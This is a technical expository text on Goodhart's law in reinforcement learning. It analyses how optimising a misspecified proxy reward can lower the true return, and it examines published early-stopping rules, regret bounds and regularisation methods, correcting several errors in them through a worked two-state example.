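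A Goodhart drop always means that the optimum has flipped, because if the run had ended at a policy that was also optimal under the true reward, no earlier point could have had a higher true return. The optimum can also flip without a drop. If the run in the example starts from "b in X, b in Y", it moves straight along the short side to the proxy's optimum. The true return rises from −1.5 to −1.0 without falling, but the final policy has a regret of 2.5.

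The proxy from the previous section that swaps the entries for X instead of Y also causes no Goodhart drop, because the true return peaks at the end of the run. Starting from the uniform policy, the true return first falls to −0.249 as the policy learns the wrong action in X, then rises to 1.0 as it learns the right action in Y. This proxy's projected angle to the true reward is 174 degrees, whereas the original proxy is only 5.7 degrees away and loses 42% of the range. The drop depends on the order in which the policy learns its actions as well as on how many of them are wrong.

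### How often a drop occurs

Karwowski and colleagues provided the first evidence on how common such drops are, using four types of environment. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024.

| Environment | How it works | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | The agent has five moves, and two opposite corners end the episode | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | A grid where an agent next to the bottom row may slip into it and incur large penalties | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
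| Random process | Transition probabilities are random, and two states end the episode | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
| Tree | Each action leads down a branch; half the leaves end the episode and half lead back to the root | depth 2 to 9 |

They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10% and 90% of the reward entries to zero. For each setting, they drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁. They took R₀ as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing the two,

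Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁,

with t between 0 and 1. Larger values of t give proxies that are further from the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues measured optimisation pressure in two ways instead of following steepest ascent. The maximum-entropy method finds the policy that maximises the reward plus a bonus at each step. The bonus is a temperature α times the entropy (randomness) of the policy in the current state. The Boltzmann method gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) is the action's optimal value under the proxy. In both cases, the policy is nearly uniform at a high temperature and nearly optimal at a low one. They defined the pressure as e^(−α) and tested 27 values between 0.01 and 0.99.

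They say exact steepest ascent was infeasible because of the number of deterministic policies. But a direction of steepest ascent can be found without listing the polytope's corners. The polytope has only |S||A| inequalities, so finding the direction is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle at moderate sizes.

To compare drops between environments, they rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is then the highest true return during the run minus the true return at full pressure. The preprint's formula reverses the two terms, so its result can never be positive, yet the paper counts a drop whenever the result is greater than zero. The conference version corrects the formula in the main text but not in an appendix. The error appears to be only in the written formula, since the reported counts make sense with the corrected sign.

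True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. The two measures of pressure gave similar results. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the effect is common but not universal.

The 19.3% figure is an average over the chosen environments, so it does not estimate how often proxies fail in practice. The proxies are random mixtures, whereas a person who writes or learns a reward tends to make particular kinds of mistakes. Both rewards in a pair also come from the same distribution. In many environments, this distribution gives positive rewards to terminal states and negative rewards to all others, so both rewards favour ending the episode. The data points are not independent either, because each run supplies ten proxies based on one pair of rewards.

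The remaining 80.7% includes runs where the true return rose throughout but ended at a policy that was still far from optimal, so we can infer little from it about how often the proxy's optimal policy was a good one. The 19.3% includes even very small drops in true return.

Karwowski and colleagues also looked for features that predict the size of the drop. The main experiment varied too many things at once, so they generated separate sets of random processes and varied one feature in each. The baseline had 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

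| Feature | Correlation with size of drop |
|---|---|
| Projected angle between the rewards | 0.29 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Share of rewards set to zero | −0.09 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

The angle correlates most strongly with the size of the drop, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variance. This fits the geometry, since the drop also depends on which sides the run meets and how far it travels along them. The discount factor has a statistically clear effect but accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. On the fitted line, the average drop rises from 0.3% of the range at γ = 0 to 1.0% at γ = 1.

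The discount factor matters much more in the two-state example than with random transitions. The true return peaks at 0.249 whether γ is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, but it then drops by 4%, 17% and 42% of the range, respectively. This is probably because random transitions, like those in the STARC experiments, rarely create states like Y, so the average drop with random transitions is a poor guide to environments that have such states.

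The finding that the number of states had no effect has a similar limitation. Karwowski and colleagues repeated the test with larger processes and again found no significant correlation. They take this to suggest that the problem will persist in larger, more realistic settings. However, adding states to a random process does not add the long corridors or traps that a larger realistic environment might contain.

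They also found that the peak tended to come later when the proxy was closer to the true reward (a correlation of −0.34 between angle and the pressure at the peak). The drop after a later peak can still be large. If the proxy's gap in Y were −0.005 instead of −0.05, the true return under the maximum-entropy method would peak at 0.231, at a temperature of 0.20, and would still end at −1.0. But at a temperature of 0.01, roughly the lowest in the experiment, it would have fallen only to −0.06. Someone who stopped measuring there would record a drop of 0.29 instead of 1.23.

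### Do real algorithms follow steepest ascent?

We can solve the maximum-entropy method exactly in the two-state example, where the policy depends only on the immediate reward gaps. At temperature α, the probability of action a is 1/(1 + e^(−1/α)) in X and 1/(1 + e^(0.05/α)) in Y. The true return is

0.25 tanh(0.5/α) − 1.25 tanh(0.025/α),

where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The Boltzmann method gives the same policies here, because the optimal values of the two actions differ by the same gap.

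As the temperature α falls, the true return rises to a peak of 0.134 near α = 0.38, then falls back to zero at α = 0.12 and to −0.98 at α = 0.01. It follows the same pattern under steepest ascent, but here the peak is only about half as high. At the peak, the policy takes a in X with probability 0.93, and its probability of taking a in Y has already fallen to 0.47. Under steepest ascent, the policy has hardly changed in Y when it settles on a in X.

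The peak is lower because the maximum-entropy method does not slow the change in frequently visited states. Near the uniform policy, each probability changes in proportion to the gap alone. The policy therefore changes 20 times as fast in X as in Y, compared with 2,000 times under steepest ascent.

Each maximum-entropy policy solves a separate problem with its own temperature, but some training algorithms pass through the same policies one after another. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) studies a family of algorithms that follow a gradient through the polytope but differ in how they measure distance. These algorithms, called natural policy gradients, adjust the policy's parameters so that the policy itself moves in the steepest direction under the chosen measure of distance.

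Ordinary distance sums the squared changes in the visit counts. The method of Morimura and colleagues divides each squared change by the visit count itself, so reducing a count that is already near zero counts as a long move. The run slows near a side and never reaches it in finite time. Kakade's earlier method measures changes in action probabilities similarly and weights them by how often the agent visits each state. With either method, the path bends gradually near a side, whereas steepest ascent turns sharply.

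Müller and Montúfar plotted these paths in a process with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, from 30 random starting policies. The runs that used ordinary distance hit the boundary of the polytope, while those that used Kakade's and Morimura's methods or the ordinary policy gradient stayed inside and approached the optimum. The experiment used one reward and no proxy, so it does not measure a Goodhart drop.

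A result in Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, connects these algorithms to the temperature. If a run follows Morimura's gradient exactly and continuously, its position η at time t maximises

η · R − D(η, η₀)/t,

where η₀ is the starting point and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Training for longer is therefore equivalent to weakening a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and 1/t takes the place of the temperature.

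The same argument should apply to Kakade's method if D compares only the action probabilities in each state, since Müller and Montúfar show that this method follows the corresponding gradient. It does apply in the two-state example, where the logarithm of the ratio between the two action probabilities grows at a rate equal to the proxy's reward gap, so the policy at time t is the maximum-entropy policy at temperature 1/t. Morimura's method follows the same path here, because the policy doesn't affect how often the agent visits each state. With either method, the true return peaks at t = 2.6, falls below zero at t = 8.1 and reaches −0.98 at t = 100.

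This makes the maximum-entropy results more relevant to practice than they might seem. Müller and colleagues describe PPO and TRPO, two of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, as versions of the natural policy gradient. They also show that a run approaches the optimum slowly if the reward is almost at right angles to a face of the polytope. This is the case for a proxy near a switching boundary, which helps explain why the flip can take much longer to appear than the early improvement.

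The ordinary policy gradient behaves differently in the example. Suppose the policy stores a score for each action in each state and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The algorithm follows the gradient of the proxy return with respect to the scores. Actions in frequently visited states have a larger effect on the return, so their scores change faster. Near the uniform policy, the speed is proportional to the gap times the visits, and this product is 0.5 in X and 2.5 in Y.

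| Algorithm | Initial speed in each state | Speed in X relative to Y | Highest true return during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest ascent | gap ÷ visits | 2,000 | 0.249 |
| Natural gradient or maximum entropy | gap | 20 | 0.134 |
| Softmax policy gradient | gap × visits | 0.2 | 0 (at the start) |

With the softmax policy gradient, the true return falls from the first step, because the policy learns the wrong action in Y before the right one in X. This happens even though the projected angle is only 5.7 degrees. An angle below 90 degrees guarantees an initial improvement under steepest ascent, but not under other algorithms.

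All these runs end at the same vertex, with a true return of −1.0. The algorithm affects whether the true return improves first and how high it gets, but the final loss is the same if the proxy has a single optimal policy and the algorithm finds it.

These calculations assume exact gradients and a policy that can change independently in each state. In practice, algorithms estimate gradients from samples, and a neural network uses the same parameters in many states. Müller and Montúfar note that their description of the path does not hold for policies with arbitrary parameters. For example, if learning to take a in X also made the network more likely to take a in Y, the true return could rise further before training on the proxy shifted the policy toward b in Y.

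## Choosing when to stop

Stopping a run at the right moment would avoid the Goodhart drop. We can't see the true return during training, so we have to base the decision on the proxy, the path of the run and some limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose we know that the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, with θ below 90 degrees. We call every reward within this angle of the proxy a candidate, since any of them could be the true one. We saw that a step at an angle δ to the projected proxy can lower the true return only if δ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. Whenever the sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step lowers the return under at least one candidate.

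The sum exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos δ is less than sin θ. Multiplying cos δ by the length ρ of the projected proxy gives the proxy return gained per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop a run before the first step, from η to η′, for which

R̂ · (η′ − η) / ‖η′ − η‖ < ρ sin θ.

We can compute everything in this condition except θ from the proxy and the environment.

In the two-state example, θ is 5.7 degrees and sin θ is 0.100. Under steepest ascent from the uniform policy, the first segment gains ρ per unit of distance, so its ratio to ρ is 1 and the run may continue. After the turn, the ratio is only 0.050, which is below sin θ, so the run stops at the first side, where the true return peaks at 0.249.

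The rule also works for other training algorithms, because it uses only the steps that the run takes. The maximum-entropy path bends gradually, and its ratio falls to 0.100 at a temperature of 0.38, where the true return peaks at 0.134. The softmax policy gradient starts with a ratio of 0.052, so the rule stops it before the first step, which is correct because the true return would fall from the start. The rule finds the exact peak in these cases because the polytope has only two dimensions and the true reward lies at the edge of the range of candidates, but it usually stops earlier.

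### The algorithm

For steepest ascent, the procedure is as follows.

1. Project the proxy, measure the length ρ of the result, and set the threshold to ρ sin θ.
2. Compute the occupancy measure η of the starting policy.
3. Among all directions of length one in which η can move without leaving the polytope, find the one that raises the proxy return fastest.
4. If the gain in this direction is below the threshold, or is not positive, stop and recover the policy from η with the division formula.
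5. Otherwise, move in this direction until the run meets a new side, then return to step 3.

The pseudocode in both the preprint and the conference version of the paper by Karwowski and colleagues has the inequality the wrong way round. The loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, but the paper's theorem requires the opposite. In the example, the gain starts at 0.708 and the threshold is 0.071, so the loop would end immediately and return the starting policy.

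Both versions also compute the threshold from the length of the raw proxy instead of the projected one. This makes no difference in the example, but if we add the shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in Y, the raw proxy has length 14.2 and the threshold becomes 1.41. No direction gains more than 0.708 per unit, so the run could not start even with the correct inequality.

These errors are probably only in the printed pseudocode. Karwowski and colleagues also ran exact steepest ascent on five proxies in a process with three states and two actions. Two runs stopped just after the angle crossed its threshold, and two others never crossed it and continued to the end.

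### In what sense the stopping point is optimal

Before the run stops, no step lowers the return under any candidate, so the stopped policy is at least as good as every earlier one, whichever candidate is the true reward. Under steepest ascent, no direction from the stopping point reaches the threshold, so any later policy on the run is worse than the stopped one under at least one candidate.

The gains of other algorithms may not shrink steadily, so a step that fails the test may come before steps that would pass it. The rule may then stop too early, but the true return still cannot fall before the rule stops.

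Karwowski and colleagues also make a stronger claim, which is not true in general and for which they give no separate proof. Their corollary states that, among all policies in the run, the stopped one has the highest worst-case return over candidates of equal projected length. They print that length as θ, which must be a misprint for an arbitrary constant. We also have to remove shaping from the candidates, since it could lower every return without limit.

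It does hold in the example for a run from the uniform policy. But suppose the run starts from a policy that chooses at random in X and always takes a in Y. Steepest ascent meets the first side when the probability of a in Y is still 0.9998, and the rule stops it there. The true return is 1.499, almost the maximum. But the candidates also include a reward with gaps of 0.99 in X and −0.15 in Y, which is 5.7 degrees from the proxy on the other side. Under that reward, the stopped policy returns −3.5. Continuing to the proxy's vertex would have given a worst-case return of −1.0.

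We could instead measure how much each candidate's return has improved since the start. The claim then holds for the run above, but not for every run that turns before it stops. After a turn, the next segment may raise the return of the candidate that has improved least while lowering another's, so continuing would increase the smallest improvement.

The rule therefore protects against a drop, but not against a poor final policy. In directions where the candidates disagree, it mostly keeps the run's starting behaviour. An agent that starts from the uniform policy still chooses almost at random in Y when it stops. If it starts with a good or bad habit in Y, it keeps that habit.

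A reader of the LessWrong post by Karwowski and colleagues raised a related concern. A run that stops at its first side has usually ruled out only one action, so the policy may still be quite random in other states. The agent may then be unpredictable, and a single episode may have a very low true return even though the expected return has not fallen.

### What stopping does to fragility

If we swap the true reward and the proxy in the example, the optimum moves by 70.7 units, but the stopped policy moves by only 0.035. Its probability of taking a in Y changes from 0.49975 to 0.50025.

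The stopped policy has almost the same true return whichever of the two rewards we train on, because the run stops at the end of its first segment, which is 0.354 long and points along the projected proxy. Turning the proxy by 5.7 degrees turns this segment by the same angle and moves its end only slightly.

However, the stopping point under this rule can also jump when the bound changes slightly. The segment after the turn has a ratio of 0.050, which is the sine of 2.9 degrees. The run stops at the first side for any bound from just above 2.9 degrees up to 90, but continues to the vertex, 35.3 units away, if the bound is just below 2.9 degrees.

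A small change in the proxy can also cause this jump. With the bound still at 5.7 degrees, the run stops when the proxy's gap in Y is −0.100 but continues to the vertex when the gap is −0.101. It continues because the switching boundary, where the gap is zero, is now just over 5.7 degrees from the proxy, so b is the better action in Y under every candidate.

With the rule, the final policy jumps only where the bound guarantees that the choice is right, instead of at the switching boundary. This is an improvement if the bound is valid, but with an invalid bound the agent may make the full move in the wrong direction.

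### What stopping gives up

If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, continuing would have raised the return from 0.251 to 1.5. Stopping would have given up that gain of 1.25, or 42% of the range. When the true reward is the one in the table, stopping avoids a drop of the same size.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the loss from stopping by saying that, just past the stopping point, the return would almost surely fall under only one candidate and rise under most of the others. This applies to a path that bends gradually through the threshold. A path that turns sharply can pass the threshold by a wide margin, and the return may then fall under many candidates at once. In the example, the candidates span 11.4 degrees, 5.7 on each side of the proxy. The second segment lowers the return for a quarter of this range and raises it for the rest. If every angle in the range were equally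 likely, continuing to the vertex would raise the expected true return by about 1.25. Stopping makes sense for someone willing to give up this gain to avoid a one-in-four chance of a drop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same environments and proxies in which they had found drops in 19.3% of cases, and with the rule they found none. The theorem already guarantees this when θ is correct, so the test mainly checks the implementation. The test is more informative about how much true reward is lost by using the rule, which the table gives as a percentage for the maximum-entropy method.

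| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | A quarter of cases lost at least | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random process | 10.4% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 43.0% |
| Tree | 20.1% | 9.6% | 35.6% | 48.5% |
| Gridworld | 28.8% | 21.1% | 46.5% | 20.6% |
| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41.2% | 36.1% | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% | 71.8% | 14.4% |

The Boltzmann method gave similar results, with mean losses from 10.1% to 43.8%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average loss is about 26% with either method. Every type of environment also had cases that lost nearly everything. (The figures leave out 320 of the 30,400 cases, in which the calculation was numerically unstable.)

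The paper does not precisely define the baseline for these losses. It is probably the fully optimised policy rather than the run's peak, because no policy in a run could improve on that run's peak. The gains in the last column would then come from runs in which stopping avoided a large drop.

The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Among cases with a drop, Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line relating the loss from stopping to the size of the drop:

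loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop,

where the drop is a fraction of the range of true return. On this line, stopping pays off only if the drop it avoids exceeds 21% of the range. Smaller drops cost less than the rule does, even though the true return really would have fallen. The line explains only 23% of the variance, so it is a rough guide, but drops above 21% were uncommon in these environments. Karwowski and colleagues accordingly recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

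A reader of the LessWrong post predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In the reader's example, the proxy rewards Mario for moving right. Early training makes him more likely to fall into the first pit than pressing buttons at random would, and later training teaches him to jump over it. If a reward for falling into the pit is a candidate, training must stop before he clears the pit. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. It does if the bound is tight enough, so the rule's usefulness depends on how precisely we can estimate θ.

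### A regret bound that fails

Karwowski and colleagues also offer a bound on the regret that remains when a run ends. For a true reward and a proxy that both have length one, their Proposition 5 states that

regret ≤ D − ‖ηₙ − η₀‖ cos θ,

where D is the diameter of the polytope, and η₀ and ηₙ are the first and last points of a steepest-ascent run. The proof argues that no policy can beat the starting one by more than D, and that the run has already gained at least its distance from the start times cos θ.

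The second step is wrong once the run has turned. A run gains cos θ in true return per unit of distance only while it moves straight along the proxy. After a turn of angle δ, the rate can be as low as cos(δ + θ), which may be negative. The proof still counts distance as a gain when the true return is falling.

We can test the bound on the run that starts with a random choice in X and always takes a in Y. Without early stopping, this run travels the whole long side and ends at the proxy's optimum, 70.71 units from its start. With D = 70.71 and cos θ = 0.995, the proposition limits the regret to about 0.36. The actual regret is 2.5, or 3.5 after we scale the true reward to length one. The bound is therefore about ten times too low in this case, where the agent has travelled far in the wrong direction.

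A valid version adds up the guaranteed gain on each segment:

regret ≤ D − Σ ℓₖ cos(δₖ + θ),

where ℓₖ is the length of segment k and δₖ is its angle to the projected proxy. For the run above, this gives 73.9. It is correct but useless, since the best and worst policies differ by only 4.2 on this scale.

The original bound is valid for a run that stops before its first turn, but it is no more informative there. When the rule stops the run that starts from the uniform policy, Proposition 5 gives a bound of 70.4, while the actual regret is 1.8. Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing the diameter D with 2/(1 − γ) when D is hard to compute, which would raise the bound to almost 200.

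In a small environment, we can do much better by checking each corner. If the direction from the stopped policy to a corner makes an angle ψ with the projected proxy, and ψ is at least θ, that corner can beat the stopped policy by at most the distance between them times cos(ψ − θ). The largest value in the example is 5.3, for the corner "a in X, b in Y" under the candidate with a gap of −0.15 in Y. The stopped policy could therefore lose more from stopping too soon than from the error that the rule guards against.

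### Estimating the angle

The guarantee needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and a true reward that we do not know. If we can limit the total error in the proxy, the geometry gives us the angle. Suppose the projected true reward lies within a distance r of the projected proxy, and r is less than ρ. Then

sin θ ≤ r/ρ.

If each of the four entries for X and Y in the example could be off by 0.05, r would be 0.1 and the bound would be 8.1 degrees. If only the two entries for Y could be off, the bound would be 5.7 degrees, which is the actual angle.

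Karwowski and colleagues suggest two sources for such a limit. People who fit a proxy to data may be able to estimate its accuracy from the learning method and the amount of data. If they have an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement, they can also estimate the angle directly from a sample of evaluations.

The sample has to cover the environment. If all the data come from X, the true reward could be up to about 93 degrees from the proxy, and even the first segment of the run could lower the true return.

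This was also the main objection to the paper on LessWrong. One commenter argued that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that stop resembling the goal in some situations, so assuming a bound on the angle assumes the problem away. One author replied that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, so two rewards may look close under the behaviour people have observed and still be far apart by this measure. The theory can therefore represent such a failure, but it does not help anyone detect it. Another commenter asked how to obtain a bound on θ, and the discussion did not produce a convincing method.

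How much an error matters depends on its direction and on the algorithm. The table shows, for different bounds, the true return at which the rule would stop a run that starts from the uniform policy.

| Bound on θ | Steepest ascent | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8° | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3° | 0.249 | 0.068 |
| 5.7° (actual angle) | 0.249 | 0.134 |
| 10° | 0.249 | 0.109 |
| 20° | 0.249 | 0 |

In this example, overestimating the angle is much safer than underestimating it. A bound that is too large can only make the rule stop earlier, but one that is too small removes the guarantee. In the worst case, the run goes through the entire drop, as it does at 2.8 degrees. A bound of 3 degrees happens to work as well as the correct value under steepest ascent, but on the smoother maximum-entropy path the run already loses about half of the improvement.

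The rule also requires the occupancy measure at every step. If we know the transitions, we can get it by solving

η = (I − γΠT)⁻¹ Πμ,

where T contains the transition probabilities and Π the policy's action probabilities. (The papers omit γ, without which the matrix has no inverse.) In large environments, people would have to estimate visits from simulated episodes, which is expensive and noisy. Noise tends to make consecutive occupancy measures look further apart than they are. This lowers the measured gain per unit of distance and makes the rule stop too soon.

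### Improving the reward when the rule stops a run

We can also treat a stop as a signal to collect more information about the reward, and Karwowski and colleagues sketch a scheme for doing so. They assume access to an oracle, a procedure that takes a reward and a bound on its angle to the true reward, and returns a better reward with a smaller bound. Expert evaluations could serve as the oracle. The bounds must shrink towards zero with repeated calls.

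Training follows steepest ascent until the next step fails the test. It then calls the oracle until a step passes under the new reward and bound, and resumes from the same point. No step can lower the true return, because training takes only steps that do not lower the return under any remaining candidate reward.

In the example, training on the proxy with a bound of 6 degrees pauses at the first side. The next segment would shift visits from (Y,a) to (Y,b), so the uncertainty concerns these two actions. Suppose experts evaluate both and correct the gap to 0.05, which leaves a bound of 1 degree. The best direction now shifts visits towards a in Y. Its ratio is again 0.050, which exceeds the new sin θ of 0.017, so the run continues to the true optimum and a return of 1.5. Training needed no precise information about Y before the pause.

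The printed algorithm needs some corrections. It compares the dot product of the current position and direction with the angle θ to determine when to call the oracle. This comparison must be a misprint for the stopping test. The algorithm also has to find a new direction after each change to the reward.

A run can reach the wrong corner without ever failing the test, although Karwowski and colleagues claim that the scheme always ends at a policy that is optimal under the true reward. Suppose the run starts with a random choice in X and takes b in Y with probability 0.9999. With the proxy and a bound of 6 degrees, it first meets the side where the agent always takes b in Y, then moves along the short side to the proxy's optimum. Both segments point almost straight along the proxy, so they pass the test easily, and the true return rises throughout. No direction from this corner raises the proxy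 return, so the scheme ends there with a regret of 2.5.

To prevent this, the scheme also needs to check whether a switching boundary lies within θ of the current reward before it accepts a corner. If one does, another corner is optimal for some candidate, and the scheme should call the oracle again. At the proxy's optimum, the nearest boundary is 2.9 degrees away, within the bound of 6 degrees, so the check would show that the choice in Y was still uncertain.

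Another problem is that the scheme would never stop calling the oracle if the two actions in Y were exactly equally good under the true reward. However small the bound became, the candidates would still include rewards that favour each action, even though the choice between them makes no difference. In practice, we could end the search once the largest possible improvement was worth less than another round of evaluation.

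Karwowski and colleagues did not test the scheme. In the LessWrong discussion, one of them called it the main use of the paper's results, but acknowledged that many of the quantities it needs are hard to approximate.

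## Choosing a policy away from the corners

Early stopping keeps the proxy as the objective and halts optimisation before it reaches a corner. We can instead change the objective so that its optimum lies away from the corners, and then optimise it fully. The final policy then no longer depends on the path that optimisation took. The new objective has to be nonlinear in the occupancy measure, because a linear objective always has an optimum at some corner.

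### A bonus for randomness

Entropy regularisation, the maximum-entropy method from the training experiments, maximises

J(π) + α Σ d(s) H(π(·|s)),

where d(s) is the number of discounted visits to s, H is the entropy of the action probabilities there, and α is the temperature. Its optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q includes the bonuses the agent will collect later. When a reward change makes one action overtake another, their probabilities pass smoothly through equality.

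The bonus removes ties between optimal points in the polytope. Müller and Cayci show that the regularised problem adds a strictly concave term to the original linear programme's objective, provided every policy that randomises over all actions visits every state. If two different points were both optimal, their midpoint would score higher than either, so there is only one optimum. It lies in the interior and, because it is unique, does not jump as the reward changes.

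Xu proves a limit on how fast the policy can move. If no reward entry changes by more than ε, the action probabilities in any state change by at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

in total variation distance, which for two actions is simply the change in the probability of either one. The optimal values, bonuses included, change by at most ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument as without the bonus. Turning values into probabilities multiplies the change by at most 1/(2α).

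The table shows what happens in the two-state example when we swap the true reward and the proxy. The last column gives the return lost to randomness when the agent trains on a correct reward.

| Temperature | Probability of a in Y, true reward | Probability of a in Y, proxy | Distance the optimum moves | Return lost if the reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.7 | 1.44 |
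| 0.38 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 4.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 17.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 69.8 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the policy is still a continuous function of the reward, but the swap moves it almost as far as it would with no bonus. Continuity alone therefore does little to limit how much the policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

Xu's bound is loose here. At a temperature of 0.38 it allows a change of 6.6, although a probability cannot change by more than 1 and the actual change is 0.066. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for errors that build up after the action, but in Y both actions have the same future. The factor matters in the lobby example, where room L gives 0.01 more per step than room M. If errors of 0.01 in the two rooms reverse that difference, the probability of choosing L at the same temperature falls from 0.93 to 0.07. These errors are a fifth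 as large as those in Y, but they change the probability thirteen times as much.

### What the bonus costs

A standard argument limits the lost return to α times the discounted divergence between an optimal policy and the uniform one. In the example this is 35α, so halving the temperature halves the bound. Müller and Cayci prove that the actual loss eventually shrinks much faster, roughly as

e^(−Δ/α),

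where Δ is the smallest amount the agent loses by taking a suboptimal action once. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the two bounds differ only by factors that grow like a power of 1/α.

In the example, Δ is 0.05. Lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the lost return from 0.017 to 0.0001, a factor of nearly 150. However, the power of 1/α in the upper bound is 35, so the bound gives no information about the loss until the temperature is below about 0.00016. The exponent is a useful guide to how the loss changes with temperature, but the full bound doesn't help in choosing a temperature.

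The exponent also shows why no temperature solves the problem near a switching boundary. The policy is close to optimal only if α is well below Δ, and stable only if α is well above the change in advantage that reward errors can cause. In Y, the advantage is 0.05 and the swap changes it by 0.1, so no α meets both conditions. Müller and Cayci show that if two actions tie exactly, the policy converges, as the temperature falls, to the optimal policy closest to the penalty's reference policy, which here is uniform. With no gap in Y, the policy would therefore choose each action with probability 1/2 at every temperature, but with any gap, however small, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1 as the temperature falls.

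Entropy regularisation requires no knowledge of the proxy's error, so it can't guarantee anything about the true return. In the example, the true return peaks at a temperature of 0.38, but we could find that peak only because we know the true reward. Xu also points out that a more random policy acts less decisively and sometimes takes flawed actions whose estimated value is close to the best.

### The best guaranteed return within an angle

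When the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return over all rewards within θ of the proxy, each scaled to the same projected length ρ. Unlike their stopping rule, which considers only the policies on one training run, this method considers every policy.

The worst case has a simple formula. Suppose we measure returns from some fixed policy. Moving to another policy takes us a distance ℓ along the projected proxy and a distance h at right angles to it. The least favourable candidate leans away from this movement by the full angle θ, so the guaranteed gain is

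ρ (ℓ cos θ − h sin θ).

The formula fails for movements almost directly against the proxy, but these are never the best choice. The objective rewards progress along the proxy and penalises sideways movement, on which the candidates disagree. Karwowski and colleagues divide it by cos θ, which doesn't change the optimum. Their shorter version omits ρ from the first term, so it is correct only when the projected proxy has length one.

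This objective is concave. If we mix two occupancy measures, each candidate gives the mixture the average of their returns. The worst candidate for the mixture therefore gives it at least the average of the two separate worst cases. Every local maximum is then a global one, and standard solvers can find it without listing the corners. (The proof in the paper calls a minimum of linear functions convex, which must be a slip, since its conclusion requires concavity.)

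In the example, we measure returns relative to the uniform policy's return and set θ to its actual value, 5.7 degrees. The candidates at the two extremes are the true reward and a reward with gaps of 0.99 in X and −0.15 in Y. Both favour a in X, so the best policy always takes a there. They disagree in Y, and moving either way from the direction of the proxy lowers the return under one of them. The solution takes a in Y with probability 0.49975, which is exactly where steepest ascent first meets a side. Its guaranteed return is 0.249.

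The match with steepest ascent follows from how the guaranteed gain changes at the end of the first segment. A further step from there at an angle δ to the proxy changes the gain at a rate of ρ cos(δ + θ), which is negative exactly when the step fails the stopping test. So if a run starts in the interior and the rule stops it at the first side it reaches, no policy in the polytope has a higher guaranteed gain over the starting policy. After a second segment, the two methods can disagree.

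The objective is concave but not strictly concave, so the solution can still jump. As with early stopping, the solution moves from the first side to the proxy's corner when the bound falls below 2.9 degrees.

### Fixing the constants

Adding different constants to different candidate reward functions can change which candidate is worst for a given policy, and so which policy has the best worst case. So even after removing shaping, we have to decide what return counts as zero for each candidate.

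Measuring gains from the uniform policy gives the solution above. If we instead measure them from the policy that chooses at random in X and always takes a in Y, the solution takes a in Y with probability 0.99975. The two solutions are 35.4 units apart, although each candidate's ranking of the policies is unchanged. If we measure from a policy that people already accept, the solution can't be worse than that policy under the true reward, provided the angle bound is valid, because keeping the policy guarantees a gain of zero.

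We could also set each candidate's best possible return to zero, so that the objective minimises the largest regret. In the example, the resulting policy takes a in Y with probability 0.25, and its regret is at most 1.87 under any candidate, compared with 2.5 at the proxy's optimum and 3.7 at the first side. This objective also removes the jump at 2.9 degrees, since the solution moves gradually away from the corner as the bound grows. However, the policy's true return is −0.37, so minimising the largest regret doesn't protect against doing worse than the uniform policy.

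With returns measured from the uniform policy, the cost is the same as for early stopping.

### Staying close to a reference policy's visits

An angle bound has to hold across the whole reward table. People more often have a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and evidence that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations where that policy goes. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty from this correlation r. They scale occupancy measures to sum to one, and measure how far a policy's visits μ depart from the reference policy's visits μ₀ by the chi-squared divergence

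χ² = Σ (μ(s,a) − μ₀(s,a))² / μ₀(s,a).

Extra visits to a pair therefore count for more if the reference policy rarely goes there. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy's visits. For any policy that visits only pairs the reference policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) (proxy gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

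where both gains are relative to the reference policy. Someone who can't see the true reward can maximise the right-hand side instead. This means maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty.

If the right-hand side is positive, the true return has improved. Keeping the reference policy always gives zero, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that there may be no policy that gives a positive value.

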